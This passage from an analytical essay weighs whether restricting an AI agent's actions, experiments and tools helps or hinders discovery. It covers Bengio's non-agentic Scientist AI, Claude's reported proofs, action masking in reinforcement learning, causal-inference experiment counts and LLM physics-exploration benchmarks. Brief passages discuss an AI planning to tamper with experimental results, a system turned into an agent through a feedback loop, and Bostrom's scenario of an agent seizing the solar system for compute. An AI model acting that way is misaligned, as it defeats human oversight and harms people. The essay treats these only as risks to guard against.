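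The system would have a world model, which would generate theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which would use those theories to answer questions and assign a probability to each answer. The system would learn by adjusting its internal settings to fit its data, with no reward for changing anything outside itself. It would also start afresh with each question, so it could not carry a plan over from one to the next.

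In research, the system would take part in a cycle. It would start from existing data, form several competing theories and propose experiments to tell them apart. People would then perform or simulate the experiments, add the results to the data and begin again. Bengio and colleagues want the system to favour experiments with a high information gain, meaning that their results should greatly reduce the uncertainty about which theory is right. For an experiment $e$ with outcome $y$ and possible theories $\theta$, the expected gain in bits is

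$$I(e) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(y \mid \theta, e)}{p(y \mid e)}\right],$$

where the average runs over theories and outcomes according to their current probabilities.

Suppose a crop is failing, and a fungus and a mineral deficiency are equally likely causes. A farmer could spray one plot with fungicide. If the plot has a 90% chance of recovering when the cause is a fungus and a 10% chance when it is a deficiency, the test provides about 0.53 bits of information about the cause on average. If the chance of recovery is 50% in both cases, the result is as unpredictable as a coin toss, but it provides no information about the cause. The video of the apple also fails to distinguish between the competing theories, because they predict the same thing.

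There are too many possible experiments to score them all, so Bengio and colleagues would train a separate neural network to propose good ones. It would learn mostly from simulated experiments. The system would pick a candidate experiment and a theory it considers plausible, then generate a result that the theory predicts. From many such examples, another network would learn to estimate an experiment's information gain, so the system could learn which experiments are worth running before anyone had run one.

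This answers much of Gwern's argument that agents learn faster because they choose what to learn from. Scientist AI would choose the questions but leave the laboratory work to people, which brings back the delays Gwern warned about. The system's discoveries also depend on how many of its requests people carry out. If they refuse them all, it has only the data it started with, but if they carry out all of them, it can in principle find whatever an agent with its own laboratory could find.

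Thinking and acting are also harder to separate than they seem. Bengio and colleagues say that someone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly feeding its answers and the resulting observations back into it. The research cycle is a similar loop that includes people. As safeguards, Bengio and colleagues would have the system treat its own computations as outside the experiment, so that it doesn't plan to tamper with the results, and use a Scientist AI to screen out dangerous or unethical proposals. This screening also restricts which experiments the system can get done.

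The Scientist AI proposal is a research plan, so it has no record of discoveries to judge it by. Bengio and colleagues point to protein structure prediction as proof that AI can advance science without being an agent. That success supports the view that existing data can contain more than people have extracted from it. However, the prediction programs learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring.

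### The proofs of late 2026

The best evidence for this view comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero, which determine how regularly the prime numbers occur. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, recalls that the mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that people valued such problems partly because a solution would probably require a new type of mathematics or an unknown connection between two areas.

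Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it. The proof depends directly only on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean. Every step therefore follows from definitions and axioms, and the proof uses no measurements of the physical world.

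Less than two weeks later, on 2 December, Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem. A rotation of ordinary three-dimensional space leaves one line, its axis, where it is. A Hilbert space has lengths and angles like ordinary space but can have infinitely many dimensions, and mathematicians wanted to know whether every well-behaved transformation of one must also keep some smaller part of it within itself. An internal Claude model showed that the answer is no by constructing a transformation that has no such part. According to *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026), Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. The audit rebuilt the Lean proof from its source files and passed it through three independent checkers.

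### What the systems could do

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes in detail an earlier attempt by Claude on the Riemann hypothesis. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros lie where all of them would if the hypothesis were true. Claude's attempt on the hypothesis failed, but it raised this figure to 67.2%.

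Claude first tried 650 ideas without success. When Sumner asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. They ran 2,400 computer commands, wrote hundreds of short programs, compared their ideas with known zeros and reviewed each other's work. Two of the copies developed the main ideas, while 30 others tried to find new ones and failed. Sumner mostly sent encouragement. Across both sessions, Claude wrote 31 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and produces.

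Claude could have done almost all of this inside a sandbox. The main exception was downloading 54 papers to make sure that nobody had already found the result. Claude also recommended that a human number theorist check the work, and two of Anthropic's mathematicians did so. The result came from combining a recent series of papers by four mathematicians with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. Other number theorists could have read the same papers, so this is a clear case of a discovery made by combining existing material.

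The proof in November involved more human guidance. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's account that he led the work towards a promising combination of ideas, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October with a result that OpenAI had just announced and ends on 16 November. If the pair had lost access to new publications in September, they would have lacked that starting point. Access to other people's discoveries is a much smaller freedom than running experiments, but it can still matter.

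These projects did need a lot of computation. Alpöge has not disclosed how much the proof took, but Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) argues that computation was central to the achievement and that the amount used was far beyond what an individual could afford. A team of AI agents at Anthropic used about six billion tokens to translate the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, nearly 200 times as many as Claude used to improve the bound on the zeros.

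A strict limit on computation would probably hinder work like this long before a ban on laboratory equipment or web forms did. But computation also has consequences for the outside world. Williams cites a scenario from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI agent asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware. Alpöge and Claude needed much less, but only because their company had already built or rented its computers. These projects show that a model can make major discoveries with few external actions. Because none of them was an ablation, they don't show whether the model would have made more discoveries, or made them sooner, with greater freedom.

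### Training on 1911

Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could arrive at general relativity. Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025), in *The Einstein Test*, had already suggested judging machines by their capacity for creative and disruptive insights of this kind.

A library from 1911 is far better evidence than a video of an apple. It includes Einstein's special theory of relativity, Bernhard Riemann's geometry of curved spaces and about half a century of work on the unexplained motion of Mercury. An AI that derived general relativity from this library would have made one of the great discoveries in physics without taking any external action.

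A failure would be harder to interpret. A present-day model has been trained on Einstein's work, so researchers would have to train a new one on old texts alone. Far less text survives from before 1911 than exists today, and the model might be too weak to do advanced physics. A modern preface in a reprinted book could leak the answer, and so could a question that asked for a theory of gravity based on curved space. The exact cut-off also matters, because in 1911 Einstein published a prediction of how much starlight bends near the sun that was only about half the right amount.

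At least one such trial is under way or has taken place. *A Thought‑Experiment Challenge*, by AI Explorer, describes Alec Radford, known for his work on the early GPT models, testing a GPT-style model trained only on physics literature up to 1911. The trial has no established outcome, so it is not evidence for or against the view.

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), of Google DeepMind, gives a reason to expect failure. He starts from a letter in which Einstein described discovery as an intuitive jump from experience to basic principles, followed by logical deduction. Language models are good at finding patterns in data and are rapidly mastering deduction, but Zahavy argues that they have no mechanism for the jump, by which he means inventing a new hypothesis that explains the facts. He chose general relativity as his example because Einstein had so little data to work from.

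If Zahavy is right, current models fall short as reasoners, but that doesn't mean they need more freedom to act. Einstein made the jump to his theory of gravity without a laboratory, and a model that can't think of the right theory might not think of it after another measurement either. The proofs of late 2026 don't refute Zahavy, who already expected rapid progress in deduction, but they do show models having some ideas of their own. Claude suggested how long a chain of constructions in the Riemann proof had to be, a step that Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. The model also had to invent the transformation that settled the invariant subspace problem. Both ideas only had to be logically correct, though, whereas a theory of gravity also has to fit the physical world.

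### Facts that nobody can deduce

The main objection to using mathematics as evidence is that it contains no facts that someone has to measure. The answer to the Riemann hypothesis followed from axioms and definitions available to everyone, so a reasoner with unlimited time could have found the proof by checking every possible argument in order of length. In Liu and colleagues' chemistry experiment, by contrast, the agent could not have deduced from the team's instructions which oxidant would give the most dye.

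A reasoner can also easily check whether its mathematics is right. After the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky predicted that the same methods would make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. An agent can test a proof in Lean thousands of times without leaving its sandbox, and it learns from every failure, but to test a new catalyst, someone has to mix the chemicals. Williams writes that the intelligence behind the proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, and that the same models could still struggle to plan a wedding.

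A supporter of the view can reply that the difference between mathematics and chemistry is partly one of computing power. Physicists know the laws that govern the electrons in a chemical reaction, so a sufficiently powerful computer could predict many results that chemists now measure. Better reasoning would then replace some experiments. This reply works less well in biology, where much depends on accidents of history. The laws of physics allow a virus to have any of an enormous number of genetic sequences, so someone has to take a sample to find out which one is infecting a patient.

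## The case that limits help by shrinking the search

Supporters of limits point out that an agent needs more trials to search through more options. The solvent ban showed that removing mostly poor options can help an agent that can run only a few tests. But the numbers of good and bad mixtures were known in that example, while a real designer has to choose the limit before anyone knows where the answer is.

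### One breakthrough among 1,000 options

Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 options is a breakthrough, and the agent has no idea which. It can test 100 options, so its chance of finding the breakthrough is 10%. Now a designer restricts the agent to 200 options, and $r$ is the probability that the breakthrough is one of them. The agent can test half of these, so it has a 50% chance of finding the breakthrough if it is among them and no chance otherwise. Its overall chance of success is therefore $r/2$, which is higher than 10% whenever $r$ is more than 0.2.

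If a designer chose the 200 options at random, the probability of keeping the breakthrough would be 0.2. When tests are this scarce, the limit helps as long as the designer chooses better than chance. The more tests the agent can run, the better the designer must choose for the limit to help.

| Tests the agent can run | Chance without the limit | Chance with the limit | The limit helps if |
|---|---|---|---|
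| 100 | 10% | $r/2$ | $r$ is above 0.2 |
| 500 | 50% | $r$ | $r$ is above 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 100% | $r$ | never |

With 500 tests, the restricted agent tries all 200 of its options and then has nothing to do with the other 300 tests. With 1,000 tests, the unrestricted agent is certain to succeed, so the limit can only hurt. If a designer keeps $K$ of $N$ options and the agent can run $T$ tests, the limit helps only if

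$$r > \frac{\max(K, T)}{N}.$$

Suppose a designer with good judgement sets a limit that leaves the breakthrough among the allowed actions 80% of the time. The limit raises the agent's chance of finding it from 10% to 40% if the agent can run 100 tests, but lowers that chance from 100% to 80% if it can run 1,000.

Better judgement by the agent has a similar effect. Suppose the agent can rank the options well enough that its first 100 tests include the breakthrough 60% of the time. No limit can raise its chance above $r$, so a limit can now help only if $r$ is more than 0.6, instead of 0.2. A larger budget or better judgement reduces the benefit of a limit but not the loss, so a limit that helps a weak agent may hold back a strong one.

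The same two effects appear in the theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. *Learning to Reason as Action Abstractions with Scalable Mid-Training RL* (2025) derives an upper bound on the number of rounds an agent needs to learn the best policy. If there are $|S|$ situations and $|Z|$ permitted actions, the bound grows in proportion to

$$|S|\,(|Z| - 1),$$

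which is the number of wrong choices the agent has to rule out. Cutting 51 actions to 11 makes the bound five times smaller. But the policy is then the best only among the 11 actions that remain, and the paper treats the loss from removing good actions as a separate quantity, the pruning error.

### Fewer buttons

Video games are convenient for testing this because researchers can add and remove buttons. *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki, 2020) begins with competitions in which people train agents to play Doom and Minecraft. All the top entrants had changed the agent's controls. The shooting game Doom has 38 buttons, which allow about 275 billion combinations, and five continuous controls such as mouse movement. The winner of one Doom track reduced these to six actions, and the winner of the other to 256. The winning Minecraft entry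 used ten. Entrants often removed "sneak", which the task didn't need, and "backward", because an untrained agent that presses buttons at random tends to move back and forth on the spot.

Winning entries are weak evidence, since a practice that all the top entrants share can't explain why one of them beat the rest. Kanervisto and colleagues therefore trained agents that differed only in their controls. In a toy task, agents had to reach a goal on a flat surface. Those that could only turn and move forward learned faster than those that could also reverse and move sideways. At one point the paper cites this as evidence that removing actions can do harm, but its learning curves show the opposite. Agents that decided on each button separately also handled extra buttons better than agents that picked from a single list.

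The results on six Atari games were less clear. The full set of controls has 18 actions, of which Breakout needs only four and Space Invaders six. Gravitar uses all 18, so there was nothing to remove. Overall, the agents did about equally well with the full and reduced sets. In the racing game Enduro, they did better with the full set, although the extra actions gave them nothing new to do.

Kanervisto and colleagues found that removing too many actions hurt performance in Doom. The smallest action set let the agent move forward, turn left and, in the fighting scenario, shoot. An agent with those controls can still face any direction, but it has to turn three-quarters of a circle to look right. Agents with more buttons did better in the two harder scenarios, collecting medical kits in a maze and fighting enemies. With continuous mouse control, however, agents learned only the easiest task.

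The strategy game StarCraft II has hundreds of basic actions, and details such as where on the screen to carry one out can multiply these into millions or billions of possibilities. For each of four small tasks from the game, the researchers kept only the actions that optimal play requires. This made no difference in two tasks, moving soldiers to collect objects and defeating a small army. It sped up learning in the other two, gathering resources and training soldiers, and considerably improved the final score in the soldier-training task. An agent with every action could in principle have matched that score, but it had not done so by the end of training.

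The StarCraft limits were deliberately loose. The researchers knew what good play required and kept all of it, which amounts to setting $r$ to 1. The smallest Doom set, by contrast, removed something useful. Kanervisto and colleagues advise starting with only the necessary actions and, once the agent can learn, adding others back if it needs them to perform well.

### Hiding useless actions

Many actions are useless only in certain situations. A player can't open a door that isn't there. Invalid-action masking deals with this by hiding, at each step, the actions that a designer or the rules of the game mark as useless or forbidden. The agent normally gives every action $a$ in situation $s$ a score $z_a(s)$ and turns the scores into probabilities. With a mask $m(s,a)$, which is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for a hidden one, the probabilities become

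$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{m(s,a)\, e^{z_a(s)}}{\sum_b m(s,b)\, e^{z_b(s)}}.$$

If four actions have equal scores, each has a probability of one quarter. Hiding one raises the probability of each of the other three to one third. Training also doesn't change the hidden action's score at that step, so the agent learns nothing about that action from it.

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, compared masking with the common alternative of allowing invalid choices and deducting points for them. Their agents gathered resources in a simple strategy game. At each step, the agent had to name the square holding the unit it wanted to command, and usually only two squares held one. A random choice was therefore right 12.5% of the time on a 4-by-4 map, but only about 0.35% of the time on a 24-by-24 map. The researchers tried four penalties,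 from zero to one point, and trained every agent for 500,000 steps. They also retested the masked agents without the mask.

| Map size | Best score with any penalty setting | Score with masking | Masked agent, mask removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 17.4 |

On the larger maps, the agents without a mask learned almost nothing. Under the heaviest penalty, agents stopped making invalid choices but also stopped gathering anything, even on the smallest map. Masked agents found their first reward within 0.1% of the training time on every map. The mask hid only choices that could never have achieved anything, so it ruled out no good strategy. A score of 40 wasn't the maximum, however. On the smallest map, agents with the same mask but a different training rule learned to cross the map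 for more resources and scored 59.6.

Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, explain why useless options do so much damage. Suppose an agent has to walk down a corridor and then descend a staircase. "Descend" does nothing in the corridor, so training makes the agent less likely to choose it. The agent uses one neural network for every location, and the change carries over to the staircase, which the agent has not yet reached. When it gets there, it has all but stopped trying the one action it needs. If there are $n$ actions and $s^*$ is the staircase, the probability of descending after $T$ training steps is at most

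$$\pi_T(\text{descend} \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n},$$

where $K_T$ grows with every step that discourages the action elsewhere. The proof covers a simplified network, but real networks behaved similarly. In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, the probability of descending at a staircase fell from about 2.3% to below 0.01%, and it stayed below 1% for more than 100 million frames of play.

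This is another argument for limits. Besides using up trials, as in the 1,000-option example, extra options can teach an agent to avoid the rare action that leads somewhere new.

Masked and unmasked agents finished with much closer scores in Craftax than in Huang and Ontañón's experiments. With the most capable type of network, masked agents averaged 45.6 and unmasked ones 43.9, and in a simpler version of the game the unmasked agents scored slightly higher. Given enough training, the unmasked agents mostly relearned what they had suppressed, so masking mainly saved time.

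Agents trained with the mask also came to depend on it. When the researchers removed it, these agents' average score in Craftax fell from 45.6 to −0.9, a much larger drop than in the earlier experiment. They had never had to work out which actions were possible. Zabounidis and colleagues then trained masked agents to predict the mask as well. These agents scored 48.8 with the real mask and 43.2 with their own predictions. An agent trained under a limit may therefore do badly once the limit is removed, unless it has also learned to predict which actions the limit allows.

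### A bet on where the answer isn't

A limit helps only if its designer knows which options don't contain the answer. Game researchers can remove actions safely because they know how to play the game. Designers know the least about what to rule out when the search is for something new, because experts who could reliably identify the 800 options that don't contain the breakthrough would already know a good deal about it.

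A supporter of limits can reply that designers often know which actions are irrelevant without knowing the answer. Nobody needs a winning strategy to see that commanding an empty square is pointless. *Where to Intervene* (2025) gives a precise condition: an action is redundant if it affects neither the reward nor what happens next. Removing such actions introduces no bias in principle, and it can save a great deal of data. With $n$ samples and $d$ inputs to learn from, including the agent's actions, the error bound shrinks at the rate

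$$n^{-\beta/(\beta + d)},$$

where $\beta$ measures how smooth the unknown function is. If $\beta$ is 2, halving the bound takes 32 times as much data with eight inputs and 1,024 times as much with 18.

This holds only if the designer correctly identifies the redundant actions, and a necessary action can look irrelevant. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) tested language models on 47 office, shopping and similar tasks in simulated software with more than 300 tools. Gemini-3-Flash, the best model tested, completed 55.3% of the tasks when it could see every tool, but only 13.5% when it saw just the 30 tools whose descriptions most resembled the request, and about 28% when it saw 60. A request to send someone a message doesn't mention that the agent may first have to look up an ID or unblock the contact, so the shortlist could leave out the tools for those steps.

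Li and colleagues also varied the number of irrelevant tools. Extra tools clearly hurt two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, but had little effect on Gemini-3-Flash and Claude Opus 4. For the stronger models, a shortlist could therefore reduce confusion very little, but it could still make a task impossible by leaving out a necessary tool.

Even a correct shortlist can make a strong model perform worse. *InData* (K, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) tested models on analysing tables of data, first with 100 tools and then with only those used in a known correct solution. A small model, xLAM-1B, improved from 11.1% to 42.8% on easy questions. A much larger one, Qwen3-Next-80B, fell from 77.7% to 70.4% on hard questions, although its shortlist had enough tools to answer all of them. The 1,000-option example assumes a single right answer, but these questions can often be solved in several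 ways, and a list built from one solution rules out some of the others. The questions in both tests had known answers, so neither measured discovery directly.

Finding out which actions are useless can also be expensive. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, point to building design, where each action changes the current plan and it may take extensive simulation to check whether the new plan meets the requirements. They studied an agent that has to learn the mask for itself, and whose attempt ends as soon as it chooses an invalid action. If an attempt has up to $H$ steps and the mask depends on $d$ unknown numbers, the best possible algorithm has a worst-case regret after $T$ attempts of between

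$$\frac{H}{4}\min(T, d-1) \quad \text{and} \quad H\min(T, d).$$

In the worst case, the agent must make a failed attempt for nearly every unknown. A designer who supplies the mask spares the agent these failures, but may have to do similar work to figure out the mask.

### Bets on unknown algorithms

The search for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers, shows how such bets turn out when nobody knows the answer. The usual method for multiplying two 2 by 2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. Applied twice, it multiplies two 4 by 4 matrices in 49 multiplications instead of 64.

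Moosbauer and Poole (2025), in *Flip Graphs with Symmetry and New Matrix Multiplication Schemes*, started from correct methods for multiplying matrices and made random changes that kept them correct, looking for changes that saved a multiplication. They considered only methods with certain symmetries, because many good methods, including Strassen's, have them. They found a way to multiply 5 by 5 matrices in 93 multiplications, when the best general method had needed 97, and 6 by 6 matrices in 153 instead of 160. An earlier search of the same kind, without the symmetry restriction, had found the method that needed 97. The new search also used different starting points, so symmetry may not explain all of the improvement.

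Moosbauer and Poole knew what earlier answers had in common, and that was enough to produce records without knowing the new answers in advance. But they also report that the symmetry rule makes Strassen's own method unreachable from some starting points in the arithmetic they used for the search, which has only the numbers 0 and 1. No sequence of permitted changes can create one of that method's terms, so the search has to start with that term already in place.

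A different limit may have kept an earlier project from making a discovery. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes AlphaTensor, an agent that built multiplication methods step by step. It usually had more than a trillion possible moves at each step, even though the researchers allowed only a fixed set of coefficients, such as the whole numbers from −2 to 2. They acknowledged that this limit could make the agent miss efficient methods. AlphaTensor set many records, including 47 multiplications for 4 by 4 matrices in arithmetic with only 0 and 1, but it didn't get below Strassen's 49 in ordinary arithmetic.

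Others later reached 48 multiplications with complex numbers, and Dumas (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, reached 48 with fractions. The version in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026), by Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, works in any number system that allows division by 2. AlphaTensor's restriction to whole-number coefficients looked like a technical convenience, but it excluded one half, the kind of number this later method uses. This doesn't prove that the restriction kept AlphaTensor from finding such a method, because one with 48 multiplications and small whole numbers may also exist.

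Making the limit temporary reduces the risk of excluding useful actions. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a technique called growing action spaces, in which an agent starts with a few actions that are easy to explore and gradually gains more. The small initial search speeds up early learning without permanently lowering the best performance the agent can reach. Because training continues as actions are added, the agent can also learn when to use them, which the masked agents in Craftax never had a chance to do.

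## How much can be learned without running experiments?

Some questions about cause and effect can't be answered from observational data alone, however much of it an agent has and however well it reasons, but one well-chosen experiment can settle them. A capable reasoner can therefore manage with little freedom to act only if the evidence it already has favours the right answer. For some problems, causal inference, the study of how to tell what causes what, lets us check exactly whether it does.

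### Three genes

Suppose a biologist records whether three genes, X, Y and Z, are on or off in many cells. Each gene is on in half of the cells. X and Y are in the same state in 90% of cells, and so are Y and Z. X might control Y, which controls Z. Z might instead control Y, which controls X. Or Y might control both X and Z.

All three arrangements predict the same data. In each of them, X and Z match in 82% of cells, and once the biologist knows the state of Y, the state of X reveals nothing more about Z. The probability of finding the genes in states $x$, $y$ and $z$ is

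$$P(x)P(y \mid x)P(z \mid y) = P(z)P(y \mid z)P(x \mid y) = P(y)P(x \mid y)P(z \mid y),$$

where the expressions belong, in order, to $X \to Y \to Z$, $Z \to Y \to X$ and $X \leftarrow Y \to Z$. They are equal because $P(x)P(y \mid x)$ and $P(y)P(x \mid y)$ are both the probability of $x$ and $y$ occurring together, and the same goes for $y$ and $z$. Recording a million more cells wouldn't help, and neither would a more intelligent biologist. The webcam video of the apple had the same defect, since Newton's and Einstein's theories predicted the same pixels.

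Now suppose the biologist forces Y on in every cell, overriding whatever normally controls it.

| True arrangement | Cells with X on | Cells with Z on |
|---|---|---|
| $X \to Y \to Z$ | 50% | 90% |
| $Z \to Y \to X$ | 90% | 50% |
| $X \leftarrow Y \to Z$ | 90% | 90% |

Forcing Y on would distinguish all three possibilities in one experiment. If a rule forbade touching Y, the biologist could force X on instead, which would change the other genes only if X is at the start of the chain. If they don't change, forcing Z on would show whether Z is at the start. If the other genes still don't change, Y must control both X and Z. The rule therefore adds at most one experiment, but a rule against touching any gene would make the discovery impossible.

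Observation alone can sometimes show which genes control which. If X and Z both control Y, X and Z are unrelated across all cells but related among cells in which Y is on, and no other arrangement of the three genes produces this pattern. Without feedback loops or unmeasured common causes, three variables allow 25 possible causal diagrams. Perfect observational data would sort these into 11 groups, but only four diagrams would be alone in their group: the one with no links, and the three in which two unlinked genes both control the third.

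### Counting experiments

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, worked out how many experiments are always enough to find every causal link among $N$ variables. In each experiment, the researcher sets some variables at random and observes the rest. Observing without setting any variables also counts as an experiment. They assumed that there are no unmeasured common causes, no feedback loops and no bias in which cases enter the data, and that the researcher has enough data to see every dependence exactly.

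For two of the variables, A and B, an experiment that sets only A shows whether A directly influences B. If A doesn't, B might still influence A, or there might be no direct link. To find out which, the researcher has to run another experiment that sets only B or leaves both alone. Each pair therefore needs up to two experiments, not counting any that set both A and B, since those reveal nothing about the link between them.

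A researcher who can set only one variable at a time needs $N - 1$ experiments in the worst case, provided there are more than two variables. One who can set any number together needs

$$\lfloor \log_2 N \rfloor + 1,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The paper's abstract gives this as $\log_2(N) + 1$, which is exact only when $N$ is a power of two.

The formula comes from giving each variable its own pattern across the experiments, such as "set, left alone, set". With $m$ experiments there are $2^m$ patterns. For any two variables with different patterns, at least one experiment sets one and not the other. Only the pattern "set every time" has to be avoided, because a variable with that pattern may never get the second test it needs. So $m$ experiments can handle $2^m - 1$ variables. Three experiments are enough for seven variables, and an eighth variable requires a fourth experiment.

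| Variables | Experiments needed, setting one at a time | Experiments needed, setting any number together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 100 | 99 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 10 |

Following the familiar laboratory rule of changing one thing at a time doesn't prevent any discovery here, but with 1,000 variables it requires about 100 times as many experiments in the worst case. A looser limit adds fewer experiments. For 16 variables, the method of Eberhardt and colleagues takes five experiments with no limit, seven if the researcher can set as many as four variables at once, and 15 if the researcher can set only one.

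These are worst cases, in which every variable is directly linked to every other. Real networks usually have far fewer links, and observation can show that many links are absent. However, each of ten experiments on 1,000 variables would need an enormous amount of data to show every dependence exactly, so the saving in laboratory work would be smaller than it appears from the table.

### Assumptions in place of experiments

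An agent that can't experiment may still be able to work out which variable causes which if it knows something about the form the effect takes. Shohei Shimizu, Patrik Hoyer and colleagues proved in 2006 that an agent can identify the whole causal diagram from observation alone if every effect is linear, there are no loops or unmeasured common causes, and the noise in the variables isn't Gaussian (bell-shaped).

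For example, let X be the roll of one die, and let Y be X plus the roll of another. An observer who sees many pairs of X and Y, but doesn't know how they arose, can test whether X causes Y or Y causes X. If X causes Y, subtracting X from Y leaves the roll of the other die, which is equally likely to be anything from one to six whatever X was. If Y causes X, the best straight-line prediction of X is half of Y, and the error in that prediction should also be unrelated to Y. But the error is always zero when Y is 12, because both dice show six, and can be anything from −2.5 to 2.5 when Y is 7. The observer can therefore conclude that X causes Y without running an experiment.

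If both rolls had followed a Gaussian distribution, the errors would have been unrelated to the supposed cause in both directions, so the observer could not have told which direction was right.

Assumptions can replace experiments if they are true. The data can expose some false assumptions. For example, if the errors depend on the supposed cause whichever causal direction is assumed, at least one assumption must be wrong. But an unmeasured common cause can make the wrong direction look right. People usually trust such assumptions because of earlier experiments or long experience of similar systems. A well-read agent has learned a great deal from those experiments and that experience, but this knowledge is least useful in a system that works in an unfamiliar way.

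### Rooms with altered physics

In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put language models in such a system. Their test, LongChang, consists of 15 simulated rooms containing balls and boxes. One room follows ordinary physics, and each of the others has one altered law. In one, heavier objects fall more slowly. In another, two balls swap colours when they touch. In a third, whenever the red ball is launched, the green ball copies its velocity 12 seconds later.

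The models get no research task and no hint that anything is unusual. Their instructions begin "Explore freely and report what you learn." They can push, throw, hold and release objects, wait, and mark places on the floor. They can also build apparatus, such as a pendulum or a weighing platform, by specifying its parts, joints and springs. Each run lasts up to 100 turns. Another language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judges the report. A report counts as a discovery only if it states the altered law correctly, including when and to what it applies, and the recorded experiments support every claim in it.

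GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of its runs in the altered rooms, while the other 11 models made none. The percentages imply three runs per room, so Astra succeeded in seven of 42 runs. Yang and colleagues also tested Astra under other conditions.

| Conditions for GPT-6 Astra | Discoveries in 42 runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Free exploration, up to 100 turns | 7 | 16.7% |
| No ability to build apparatus | 2 | 4.8% |
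| Up to 500 turns | 6 | 14.3% |
| Told to look for altered laws and given a clue | 12 | 28.6% |

Removing Astra's ability to build apparatus is a true ablation, and it cut the number of discoveries from seven to two. If building made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six, so the result is only suggestive. Astra also chose when to build, and built successfully in only 11 of its 45 runs across all the rooms. The comparison therefore measures the value of having the option to build, not what the apparatus contributed in any particular run.

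The 100-turn limit did not constrain Astra. It stopped on its own after about 40 turns whether it was allowed 100 or 500, sometimes with questions still unanswered.

The clue removed none of Astra's available actions, but it narrowed what Astra had to think about. With the clue, Astra made more discoveries in fewer turns, about 31 on average. Chance alone could produce such a difference about three times in ten. If the effect is real, part of the difficulty is noticing that there is something to investigate.

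Two runs in the same room differed in whether the agent followed up on an unexpected movement. In this room, a steady force pushes the red ball north, and pushing or throwing any object pauses the force for ten seconds. Astra was holding the blue ball for a collision test when the red ball began to move on its own. It postponed the test, measured the delay, checked whether pushing the blue ball also restarted the delay, and worked out the law. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar movement and continued with its original plan.

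Astra could also choose an experiment to distinguish between two explanations, as the biologist did by forcing Y on. It had seen a red ball and a blue ball change colour when they collided, and change back when they collided again. The balls might have been swapping colours, or each might have been flipping between red and blue. Astra then made two red balls collide. Both stayed red, which ruled out flipping.

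Other models used their freedom more fully but discovered less. Two versions of GLM used about 90 turns per run and built working apparatus in every run, but made no discoveries. Models also reported altered laws that didn't exist. In the ordinary room, the judge rejected 13 of 36 reports for false or unsupported claims. For example, DeepSeek-Flash concluded that a grey tile had less friction because a ball travelled further on it, but the ball was already moving before each push.

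The score of zero is harsh on Claude Opus 5, which identified the altered law in seven runs, only one fewer than Astra. None of its reports passed the check on evidence, so some of the gap between the two models reflects how carefully they matched their claims to their experiments. OpenAI makes both Astra and the judge, and the two OpenAI models tested had the highest scores for evidence. A judge from another company would have made that comparison more convincing.

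All 12 models had the same freedom to act, but by the study's measure only Astra made any discoveries. Taking away the apparatus could not have lowered the other 11 models' scores, because they discovered nothing with it. The restriction would have made no difference to them, but only because they weren't yet capable enough to make discoveries with the apparatus.

### Chosen and given data

LongChang doesn't show how much of Astra's success came from choosing its own experiments. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) makes the clearest comparison. It has 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion, such as a force that periodically reverses or invisible particles that attract visible ones. In each round, a model places test particles, decides when to measure them, and sees where they go. After at most 16 rounds, it has to explain the law in words and write a program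 that predicts new movements.

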